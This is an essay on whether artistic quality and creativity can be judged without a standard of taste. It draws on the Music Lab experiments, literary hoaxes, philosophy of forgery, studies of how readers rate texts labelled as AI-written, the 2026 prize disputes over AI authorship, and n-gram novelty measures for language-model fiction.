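Grammar is probably the best model for that claim. As Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* points out, "he goed" would make more sense than "he went", but only "he went" is correct. Accepted usage makes a sentence correct, and people who have learned the rules wince when others break them. Alexander suspects that taste works similarly. Sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and laughed at it in 1950, and human nature doesn't change that fast. This is good evidence that fashion affects which *styles* people admire. It is weaker evidence about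 quality within a style, because an architect who would never build in the Beaux-Arts style may still be able to tell a fine example from a clumsy one.

Richard Wollheim raised a dilemma for Dickie that counts more heavily against the stronger claim. The people who act for the artworld either have reasons for their choices or they don't. If curators buy a painting for its composition, then the composition seems to make it good, and the purchase only recognises this. If they have no reasons, it is hard to see why anyone should care what they buy. A defender could answer that the curators' reasons are conventions, like a grammarian's. But then a curator who wanted to revive a neglected painter could say only that her predecessors had misapplied their own rules, not that the rules had been wrong, which is often what such curators believe.

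A version of the institutional view also appears in research on AI. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, count a domain as creative when a group of people, such as editors, juries or voters, decides the value of its products without fixed outside standards. This is a practical way to choose data, but it leaves open whether the group decides well.

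### Eight histories for the same songs

If fashion and institutions confer success, a work that succeeded might have failed if history had gone differently. Salganik and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale with Music Lab, an online music market that they ran in parallel versions. In two experiments with 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, visitors could play 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

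In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order. In the second, people who saw the counts also saw the most downloaded songs at the top of the list. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets them all. The last two rows below use figures for the original experiments from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

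| | Experiment 1: random order | Experiment 2: most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone who saw counts played the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that she played a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds | 0.8 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |
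| The same difference between two random halves of the people who saw no counts | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 points is more than half the average. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, Watts says that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another.

But success wasn't arbitrary. The songs that were most popular with people who saw no counts never did very badly in any world, and the least popular never did extremely well. Luck could raise or lower a song's rank in a single world, but it largely cancelled out when Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds. Those averages had a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments.

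A song's popularity when listeners can't see download counts measures its appeal to those particular listeners, which, as Salganik and Watts point out, isn't necessarily its quality. Their third experiment used 2,930 older, more international participants, whose independent choices had a correlation of only 0.37 with the younger group's. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two worlds. Music Lab can therefore separate luck from a group's existing taste, but not determine whether that taste is good.

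It is also unclear whether the counts changed anyone's opinion of a song. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected which songs people played, but not whether people downloaded a song once they had heard it. When they simulated the second experiment on this assumption, inequality averaged 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real one. So the worlds could have diverged without anybody being persuaded that a dull song was good, though some people may have been. In the third experiment, people who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, and people who saw none downloaded 14%. The counts may have led people to better songs or made the same songs sound better.

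*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports an experiment in which researchers reversed the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. Some songs kept their false popularity, but the very best ones recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

If books succeed in a similar way, few works in a canon will be bad, but many forgotten works may be as good as those that survived. The comparison probably understates the influence of reputation, since no teachers, reviewers or advertisers told Music Lab's participants what to play.

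Even a single vote can influence later ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a website. Comments given one artificial upvote attracted more upvotes. Those given one artificial downvote attracted more votes of both kinds and ended with about the same score as comments the researchers had left alone. A developer who trains a reward model on public votes is therefore also training it on the chance effects of early votes. She can avoid this in new data by hiding the running total from raters.

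### Famous novels under unknown names

Alexander gives hoaxes as another reason to be suspicious of taste, and two especially well-known ones involved novels. Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps* won the National Book Award in 1969. In the 1970s the freelance writer Chuck Ross retyped it and sent it out under the name Erik Demos. More than two dozen publishers and agents turned it down, including Random House, which had published the original. In the early 1980s Doris Lessing, by then one of Britain's most celebrated novelists, submitted a new novel as "Jane Somers". Her usual British publisher, Jonathan Cape, rejected it. Another firm published it, and it sold modestly until she revealed that she had written it.

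These stories are weak evidence that editors respond to names and not to writing, because publishers reject nearly everything, including books that later do very well. Eight publishers turned down the first *Harry Potter*. Suppose an editor accepts a really good novel by an unknown writer one time in twenty. If editors decide independently, twenty-five of them will all reject it about 28% of the time. So we would often see rejections like those of *Steps* even if editors were ten times as likely to accept a good novel as an ordinary one.

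Ross also had no comparison group. To test the editors' discernment, he would have had to send them some bad novels by unknown writers as well and compare how often they asked to see more of each kind. Editors also buy what they think will sell, which can differ from what they admire, and many may have read only a page. Hoaxes that fail rarely make the news, so the famous cases are a biased sample. Lessing's hoax includes some evidence on the other side, because people at the firm that accepted the book said it reminded them of Doris Lessing.

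### Explaining a taste and refuting it

Even if Bourdieu is right about how the professor came to prefer *Middlemarch*, it doesn't follow that she is wrong. Rejecting a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. Engineers' children may be more likely than labourers' children to learn calculus, and it may help them get good jobs, but that doesn't make calculus just a middle-class habit.

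A better argument for Bourdieu's view is that if the professor's schooling would have made her admire any novel her teachers assigned, her admiration is no evidence that *Middlemarch* is good. The novel might still be good, but she would need some other reason to think so. We can rule out the same worry about calculus because bridges designed with false calculus would fall down. To rule it out for novels, we have to find out what schooling does to readers.

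An education in taste can train perception. *Why We Like Things*, by the designer and writer Celine Nguyen, describes how the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design, gave beginners a general course in line, form, colour, contrast and material before they specialised. Josef Albers, who rejected the idea that artistic talent has to be inborn, later took this approach to Black Mountain College in North Carolina, where students criticised one another's work before the teacher did. Nguyen taught herself less systematically, by looking at thousands of posters, magazines and websites. She learned, among other things, to tell a geometric typeface from a humanist one. Anyone can test this skill, so her education gave her something besides status. Bourdieu could accept this and still ask why telling typefaces apart earns more respect than telling tractors apart. That is a fair question, but the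 answer doesn't affect which typeface makes a long book easier to read.

Later surveys also complicate Bourdieu's picture of upper-class taste. Richard Peterson and Roger Kern compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that people who liked classical music and opera best had come to enjoy more kinds of popular music. Sociologists call such people cultural omnivores. A follower of Bourdieu can reply that broad taste has become the new mark of status. Bethany Bryson's research gives this some support. She found that better-educated Americans disliked fewer kinds of music, but the kinds they did reject tended to be those whose fans had the least education. However, if narrow and broad taste both count as evidence of snobbery, it is hard to say what evidence would count against Bourdieu's theory.

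### "Taste" in the technology industry

Bourdieu's questions came up again in 2026, when people who build and fund AI systems began to praise taste as the skill that machines would leave to humans. Celine Nguyen quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who called it "a new core skill", and the investor Paul Graham, who argued that when anyone can make anything, what matters is what you choose to make. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that the talk reflects industry leaders' anxiety about losing their own skilled work to machines. Kyle Chayka, in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, calls this praise "taste-washing" and thinks AI companies want to borrow the prestige of the humanities because many people outside Silicon Valley see their products as a threat.

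Celine Nguyen's experience fits the idea of cultural capital well. At a startup where she worked, the chief executive encouraged employees to watch French New Wave films, and colleagues trusted the senior designers, who wore Issey Miyake, as much for their taste as for their work ethic. We can't tell from her account whether those designers also did better work.

She nevertheless finds Bourdieu's explanation "oppressively jaded". She always orders cardamom pastries, for example, because a former girlfriend used to bake them on Saturday mornings. This shows that a taste can have a private cause, but Bourdieu's evidence concerned averages over many people, which a single case can't refute. She also writes that she first noticed this girlfriend for her impeccable taste, so taste played a social role even in her own example.

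Her better argument comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who took from Kant the idea that someone making a judgment of taste tries to "woo the consent of everyone else". That requires giving reasons, which other people can examine whatever the person's motives are. The music producer Rick Rubin, whom some investors admire, has said that he is paid for his confidence in his taste. That confidence gives other people nothing to examine except his reputation. A founder who says his taste is impossible to explain may be right, but his employees then have to judge it by his record or his rank.

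### Separating status from discernment

Well-trained readers tend to be well-connected ones, so a researcher has to separate the two deliberately. Several comparisons would help.

| Comparison | What we would expect if verdicts express status | What we would expect if they express discernment |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, with prestigious and obscure magazines' names swapped at random | Verdicts follow the names | Verdicts follow the pages |
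| Readers with equal training but different class backgrounds | They still disagree along class lines | They mostly agree |
| Students taught to admire rejected works, and students taught to admire acclaimed ones | Each group prefers what it was taught | Both come to prefer the acclaimed works |

Two experiments come close to the last comparison. The psychologist James Cutting repeatedly showed his students Impressionist paintings that books seldom reproduce. Students who had not seen these paintings in class preferred the more famous ones, but among his own students that preference disappeared. This suggests that some of a canon's appeal comes from familiarity. Aaron Meskin and colleagues later tried the same thing with Thomas Kinkade, whose paintings of glowing cottages many critics regard as kitsch. The more often their students saw his paintings, the less they liked them. Familiarity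 alone can't explain that result, although the students may already have shared some of their teachers' prejudices. Together, the experiments suggest that exposure can make people like a good but neglected painting as much as a famous one, but doesn't make them like every painting.

Spangher and colleagues trained models to predict institutions' choices from the texts, such as which serial novels won book deals, and tried to remove misleading clues such as the time of day a text was posted. When a model can do this better than chance, the institution isn't choosing at random or by reputation alone. But vocabulary and subject matter also reveal a writer's education, so the model may have learned to recognise the prose of people like the editors. A researcher could test this by taking stories that editors had accepted, rewriting them in the speech of another class with the plot and structure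 intact, and seeing whether editors still wanted them.

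## Whether a work's origin changes its quality

Many philosophers of art think a work's provenance, meaning who or what made it, when and how, can be part of what makes it good. They therefore disagree with the premise of the hoaxes with retyped novels, which is that editors should judge the pages and ignore who wrote them.

The usual test case is the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren. In 1937 the Vermeer scholar Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of a lost Vermeer masterpiece, a picture of Christ's supper at Emmaus, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. Van Meegeren had painted it. He confessed in 1945, after the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling another "Vermeer" to Hermann Göring, and he painted one more under supervision as proof. The Rotterdam picture's reputation collapsed, although it looked the same as before.

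People learned the picture's true origin in 1945, but the origin itself hadn't changed. Someone who thinks forgeries are worse should therefore say that the picture had been worse all along and that Bredius had overrated it. Its quality fell in 1945 only if quality depends on what audiences enjoy or institutions endorse at the time.

### What there is to see in a forgery

The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued in "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965) that being a forgery makes no aesthetic difference to a picture. If van Meegeren's picture was beautiful when people took it for a Vermeer, it is still beautiful, and Lessing thought it was snobbery to mark it down for being a forgery. He agreed that it lacks originality, because Vermeer had worked out his way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren could only repeat it. But he thought originality concerned a picture's place in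 art history, not how good it is to look at.

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman replied that what people can see in a picture isn't fixed. He imagines Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a copy so good that he can't tell them apart. Knowing that one is a copy still makes an aesthetic difference to him now, because it is evidence that there may be a difference he can learn to see, and it changes how he looks at both pictures. Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fit this well. Once Bredius had accepted the first forgery, it became part of the evidence for what a Vermeer looked like, and later forgeries resembled it. After van Meegeren confessed, people sorted the pictures into two groups, and even amateurs can now tell them apart. Many say that the faces he painted look like film stars of the 1930s.

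Lessing could accept all this. If the faces were always wrong for a Vermeer, exposing the forgery only helped people notice. And Goodman's argument doesn't imply that the copy is worse, since a viewer who learned to see the difference might prefer the copy.

Kendall Walton gives origin a larger role in "Categories of Art" (1970). He imagines a society that has no painting but makes guernicas, which are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that roll or jut out. These people would take Picasso's picture for a perfectly flat guernica. Walton thinks they might find it cold, lifeless or serene, whereas we find it violent and dynamic.

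He explains this by dividing a work's features according to the category in which we perceive it. Flatness is standard for a painting, so we ignore it and respond to the figures, which vary from one painting to another. In a guernica, the figures are standard and the flatness stands out. Similarly, nobody thinks a white marble bust depicts a pale man severed at the chest, because whiteness and a cut-off chest are standard for busts.

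Walton thinks some categories are correct for a work and others aren't, so he doesn't conclude that *Guernica* is violent for us and serene for people who perceive it in a different category. A category is more likely to be correct if the work has few features that tend to exclude it from that category, the work is more rewarding when perceived that way, its maker intended people to perceive it that way, and the maker's society recognised the category. The last two considerations concern the work's history, so quality can still supervene on the work, but only if the facts about the work include that history.

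His theory is hard to apply to van Meegeren, who intended people to see his pictures as seventeenth-century Dutch paintings. It applies more clearly when people miscategorize a work that was not meant to deceive them, such as a parody that a reader takes for a serious poem.

### Works as achievements

Denis Dutton argued in "Artistic Crimes" (1979) that every work of art is partly a performance. For example, a listener might admire a pianist's speed and control on a record, then learn that an engineer sped up the tape. The sounds are the same, but he was admiring a feat that nobody performed. On this view, a forgery is worse because it misrepresents what its maker achieved. When Van Meegeren forged Vermeers, he could copy solutions that Vermeer had to work out for himself.

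Gregory Currie argued in *An Ontology of Art* (1989) that a painting or poem is more than an object or a text, and that appreciating it includes appreciating how the artist arrived at it. In his view, two artists who reached identical results by different paths would have achieved different things.

This explains why origin matters to people who aren't snobs, but it can't be a complete account of quality. A novel written without the letter "e" is difficult to write and may still be dull. Dutton could answer that an achievement includes the worth of the result as well as the difficulty of producing it. But then we need another account of what makes the result worth achieving, which brings back the earlier disagreements about judges, audiences and properties of the work.

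### Pierre Menard's *Quixote*

Copying a poem, unlike copying a painting, cannot produce a forgery. Goodman pointed out that any accurate copy of Thomas Gray's *Elegy* is as genuine as any other, whereas even a perfect copy of Rembrandt's *Lucretia* is not genuine. A literary forger has to write something new and attribute it to someone else.

Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939) is about two authors who produce the same words. Menard, a French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them, and a few of his chapters match Cervantes word for word. The narrator finds Menard's chapters much richer than Cervantes's. He reads the phrase calling history the mother of truth as routine praise of history when Cervantes writes it, but as a startling claim that history creates truth when it comes from Menard,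 a contemporary of the philosopher William James. He also finds Menard's Spanish affected and Cervantes's natural, since Cervantes wrote in the language of his day.

Danto took Borges's story about Pierre Menard to show that there are two works with one text. Goodman and Catherine Elgin replied that there is only one work and Menard merely wrote out its text again. Borges is partly joking, since his narrator is a flatterer, but the point about style is hard to dismiss, because whether a phrase is archaic depends on when somebody wrote it. It doesn't follow that Menard's chapters are better, but a critic who doesn't know their date will get some of their qualities wrong.

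### Identical works under different labels

In 2012 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom studied why people value originals more than exact duplicates. In five experiments, participants read about imaginary cases in which someone duplicated a painting or another object, such as a piece of furniture. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original artwork as a unique creative performance, much as Dutton proposed, and also because the artist touched it. The second reason has little to do with quality, because a collector may pay more for a canvas that Picasso touched even if the collector doesn't think it looks any better.

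More recent experiments compare "human" and "AI" labels. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. They told some readers that a person had written a piece of creative writing, and others that an AI model had written it or helped write it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

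ChatGPT wrote most of the texts, but one experiment in the *Online Appendix* used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Among 1,572 readers, the AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.39 points. Readers who saw the human label were told only that "a participant in a prior study" had written the story, so a famous name can't explain the gap.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of the author label. Their 254 readers each saw one of two stories of about 200 words by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line, differences that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Raj and colleagues, because a 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points here, which a study of this size would often miss.

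*The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and AI models to choose between translated passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and passages by GPT-4, in 30 literary styles. Both groups chose GPT-4's passages more often when the labels wrongly credited them to a human. The effect size (Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages) was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the models, or about 14 and 34 percentage points if choices are close to evenly split. Developers who replace human raters with models therefore have more reason to worry about labels.

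Results for pictures are similar. De Rooij's meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* found that AI labels had small negative effects on viewers' sensory and emotional responses and a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning they found in the work.

### Bias, achievement or deceit

A reader who marks a story down because it is labeled as machine-written may dislike machines, in which case her rating is biased. But the label may also give her information about the achievement, if she had taken an odd phrase for a person's hard-won insight and now thinks it took nobody any effort. Or she may object to someone passing off a machine's work as his own, which is a moral complaint about him rather than a criticism of the story.

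Deceit can't explain the results of Raj and colleagues, because the label told readers that AI was involved. Long, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which admitting up front that AI had written a public-health message made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility. When people learned about the AI afterwards, they trusted the source much less. This difference between being disappointed by a label and feeling deceived probably applies to art as well as health advice.

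Bias is harder to separate from information about achievement. Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write if it was labeled as human and 6 minutes if it was labeled as AI, and those who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more. In the studies by Raj and colleagues that measured how authentic a text seemed, perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the penalty. But enjoying a story may itself lead readers to guess that it took longer or to call it authentic. Time is also a poor measure of achievement, since a good poem written in ten minutes may be more impressive than one that took a month.

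Other results look more like bias. When Raj and colleagues told readers that a person had written the prize-winning stories with AI's help, readers marked the stories down by 0.39 points, just as they did when told that AI had written them alone. If readers were judging the person's achievement, the penalty should have been smaller when AI only helped, unless they assumed that the person had done almost nothing. In another experiment, with 3,590 participants, half judged a text's artistry and half judged its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same in both groups, although a text's origin does not change how coherent it is. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) had found the penalty mainly in first-person poems, which would make sense if readers minded that a machine has no personal experiences to write about. Later experiments did not reliably repeat that pattern.

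De Rooij's result gives the achievement reading some support, because the label mattered most for meaning, where Borges's story suggests that origin is relevant. A follower of Walton could even defend the small sensory effect, since the category in which we perceive a work changes how it looks. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the penalty is bias, and anyone who calls all of it bias is assuming that Lessing is right.

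### Two prizes in 2026

In May 2026 the British magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, chosen from 7,806 entries. Readers soon alleged that AI had written the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written, classified it as entirely AI-generated. It also flagged two other winners, by John Edward DeMicoli and Sharon Aruparayil. Nazir and Aruparayil denied the allegations. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), Nazir said a health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates to his phone.

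The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June it concluded that AI had not written the stories, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*. It then named Nazir the overall winner. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

A similar dispute followed in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". The journalist Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classified the story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI, and several African writers and publishers said that such accusations fall mostly on writers who aren't white. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that the organisers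 cleared him in November and called the matter closed. They had interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. Fleming, in *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*, adds that an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts.

Both organisers have therefore decided in the writers' favour, but they have not explained the scores to everyone's satisfaction. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that supports the allegations, says that Pangram wrongly flags only one human text in 24,000 and that it scored all 25 earlier Caine winners as human. That record is evidence against the idea that the program flags African writing simply for being African. But the error rate may be higher for some styles, and if the program misjudges one text in a style, it may misjudge others like it. Sakal's *AI Writing Controversy*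 reports that two other detectors, GPTZero and QuillBot, classified Nazir's story as human.

Dated drafts are more direct evidence of how someone wrote a story than a program's inference from its wording. But outsiders can't examine the Commonwealth Foundation's evidence. According to a CNN report cited by The Algorithmic Bridge, Pangram's chief executive offered to withdraw the accusations if that evidence convinced him, but the Foundation declined to share it.

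The question of who wrote the story has a ground truth in the strict sense, even if the public never learns it. Whether the story is any good is a separate question, and readers disagreed about that too. A judge praised Nazir's language as "precise yet richly evocative", while KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* called one of his lines, "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", completely incomprehensible. A columnist in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’* sided with Lessing. He thought the story was bad, and that this mattered more than whether AI had written it. But he also said he enjoys a novelist like Zadie Smith partly for the sense of a living author who changes over time, a view closer to Dutton's.

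Suspicion may have changed how people read the sentences. According to Sakal, Nazir said that he had tried, like the poet Derek Walcott, to depart from standard syntax and write in a regional style of his own. A reader who sees the sink as part of that tradition may find it bold, while one who thinks ChatGPT wrote it may find it a stock trick. Walton's theory predicts this difference and implies that, if the Foundation is right, the second reader has misjudged the story.

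Much of the anger was about honesty. Caine entrants had vouched that their work was original. Entangled Text, which sells writing software, reports in *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) that the new rules exclude AI-generated text even if a person has edited it. A writer who broke such a rule would deserve to lose the prize however good the story was.

### What raters should know

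The accounts of forgery give different advice about whether to tell raters where a text came from.

| View | What was wrong with the false Vermeer | What a rater should know |
|---|---|---|
| Lessing | Nothing aesthetic, but van Meegeren lied about it | Nothing about who made the work |
| Goodman | Viewers had not yet learned to see how it differed from a Vermeer | The origin, at least while she is learning to see differences |
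| Walton | Nothing, unless people perceived it in the wrong category | The kind of work it is and the tradition it belongs to |
| Dutton and Currie | It misrepresented what its maker had achieved | Who or what made the work, and how |
| The audience view | Nothing, as long as people enjoyed it | Whatever its eventual readers will know |

Lessing gives the clearest support for hiding a work's origin from raters. Hume would hide some of it, since he wants a critic to forget her friendship with the author but also to take the position of the original audience. Walton's view allows a similar compromise, in which a rater learns that a poem is a parody but not who wrote it. Dutton and Currie would say that a rater who doesn't know the origin can judge only part of the work's quality.

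A work's stated origin matters less in ordinary training comparisons, because both texts come from the same model and an accurate label favours neither. It matters when a developer compares human writing with a machine's, as in datasets that pair an expert's edit with the original draft. If raters see who wrote what, some of their votes for the human text will be due to the label. A reward model that receives only the text will learn to predict those votes from the wording, and so will reward features that nobody preferred.

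Hiding the label doesn't fully prevent a text's origin from influencing raters, because those who have read a lot of machine prose will guess. After each vote, a developer can ask the rater which text she thought a machine wrote, then check whether votes match the guesses even when the guesses are wrong.

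## Whether novelty and surprise can define creativity without a standard of taste

Whether anyone has written a sentence before is a question of fact, and a program can search for earlier copies without a standard of taste. If creativity were only novelty and surprise, a developer could reward it in a model's stories without deciding whether Milton is better than Ogilby.

Most definitions of creativity require more than novelty and surprise. In 2012 the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what they called the standard definition, which requires originality and effectiveness. Other psychologists write "useful" or "appropriate to the task" instead of "effective". Definitions need the second condition because, as Kant remarked, "there can be original nonsense", such as a random string of letters that may be new but worthless.

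### New to the maker and new in history

The British philosopher Margaret Boden requires a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that she calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because it was new to Newton. A search of old texts can only test whether a phrase is historically new. For a language model, a search of its training data comes closer to testing psychological novelty, since that is the text it could have copied from.

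Boden also sorts creative ideas by how people arrive at them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as when someone first gave a horse wings. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules of an existing style. English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used this freedom to call Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key, and so wrote music that the old rules had made impossible.

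Transforming the rules of a style produces the greatest surprise, but anyone can break a rule. A novelist could do so by printing only every third word of his manuscript. Boden needs her requirement that creative ideas be valuable to distinguish him from Schoenberg, who abandoned tonality.

### Simonton's formula

The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has turned a similar definition into arithmetic. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), the creativity c of an idea is

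c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

Here p is the idea's initial probability, which is 1 if it occurs to the person at once and 0 if it would never have come up unprompted. u is the idea's usefulness, and v is how far the person knew beforehand that it would be useful. All three run from 0 to 1. Simonton calls 1 − p originality and 1 − v surprise.

Suppose a novelist is looking for an ending.

| Idea | p | u | v | c |
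|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong ending that she was unlikely to think of | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| A cliché that she knows will work | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| A random string of letters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The strong ending, according to a reader who finds it sentimental | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The cliché is as useful as the strong ending, but it scores almost nothing because it was obvious and the writer already knew it would work. The random string scores zero because its usefulness is zero. If Simonton had averaged the three factors instead of multiplying them, the random string would have scored 0.67 and the cliché 0.33. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean of originality and effectiveness, which also gives zero when either is missing but requires someone to choose the weights.

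The last row brings taste back in, because u is a judgment of how well the ending works. Psychologists could in principle estimate p and v without judging the ending, since both describe the novelist's state of mind. Simonton defines all three from the creator's point of view, which gives the novelist the same authority over her work as Kant's young poet has over his. If readers supply u instead, someone who was moved will get 0.53 and someone who found the ending sentimental will get 0.13, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two scores.

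Usefulness, u, is easier to judge in inventions. A perpetual motion machine scores zero on it, however ingenious the design, because it can't run. Simonton accepts that usefulness is less precisely defined in the arts than in the sciences, and that people agree less about it. He mentions Emily Dickinson, a poet whose contemporaries overlooked her.

The formula also separates creativity from quality. Suppose an experienced novelist writes the same strong ending but is almost certain beforehand that it will work, so v is 0.95. Her score falls to 0.04, though every word is the same. Simonton would accept this, because he regards such knowledge as expertise and not creativity. But then c measures how much of a discovery the ending was for its author, which a reader choosing a novel has little reason to care about.

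### Letting a field decide

In *Creativity* (1996), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described creativity as the joint product of a person, a domain and a field. The domain is a body of rules and earlier work, such as English poetry. The field, which supplies u, consists of the people who decide what enters the domain, such as editors, critics and teachers. On his view, a new poem is creative only if the field accepts it. When psychologists ask a panel of experts to rate people's stories, the panel serves as a small field.

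Csikszentmihalyi thought it made sense to say that Raphael was creative in the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries but not in between, because critics' opinion of him fell and then recovered. By the same reasoning, Gregor Mendel's work on heredity would have become creative only after his death, when biologists recognised its importance. Boden would say that Mendel was creative all along and that biologists were slow to notice.

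Csikszentmihalyi's definition suits a historian who wants to know how new ideas spread, but it doesn't remove the need for taste, because the editors in the field still have to decide which poems to accept. Wollheim's dilemma about curators applies to them too, since any good reason for accepting a poem amounts to a standard of quality.

### Counting phrases nobody has used

Researchers who study language models have tried to measure creativity without asking anybody's opinion. One common method breaks a text into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and counts how many never appear in a very large collection of other text. A text with more unseen n-grams counts as more novel.

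*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of novelty with the judgments of 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and 50 on the same subjects by the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For thousands of short expressions, they judged whether each made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

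Statistical novelty did predict these judgments, with the odds that a writer would find an expression creative nearly doubling for each standard deviation of novelty. However, writers judged expressions in the statistically most novel quarter to be uncreative about 91% of the time. Even a perfect measure would have put many uncreative expressions in that quarter, because writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average statistical novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order and gets its force from the story around it.

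The opposite failure, novelty without sense, resembles the eyeball kicks in DeepSeek's fiction. In a smaller follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, GPT-5 wrote that a man said his blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase was highly novel but did not make sense to the readers in context. In the OLMo models' passages, but not in the human ones, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context.

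Saakyan and colleagues count an expression as "appropriate" if it makes sense in context, which is a lower standard than a critic would use, since a sentence can make sense and still be dull. This is probably the best way to keep taste out of the definition, because readers can check for nonsense more easily than for merit. But the check still needs readers. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to find the expressions the writers had picked out, it scored about 41 out of 100 for the novel ones and only about 14 for those that didn't fit, though a score of 100 was impossible because the writers themselves disagreed.

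Other researchers measure novelty and quality separately and then combine them. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored originality as the share of a text's n-grams missing from a model's training data, and used GPT-4o to rate quality. It combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.5.

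The originality and quality scores often moved in opposite directions. Raising a model's temperature, which makes it choose less probable words more often, steadily increased originality, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as the text became worse. Larger models and models trained further after the initial stage did better overall. In single lines of poetry, the further-trained OLMo model roughly matched humans for quality (0.62 against 0.63), and 71% of its five-word sequences were new, compared with 36% of the human ones.

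That doesn't show the model was more original than the poets. If a poem was already in the training data, the program would count its lines as copied, even though the poet wrote them first. *Paradise Lost* would score zero for originality against any collection that includes it. Saakyan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing passages that weren't in the training data.

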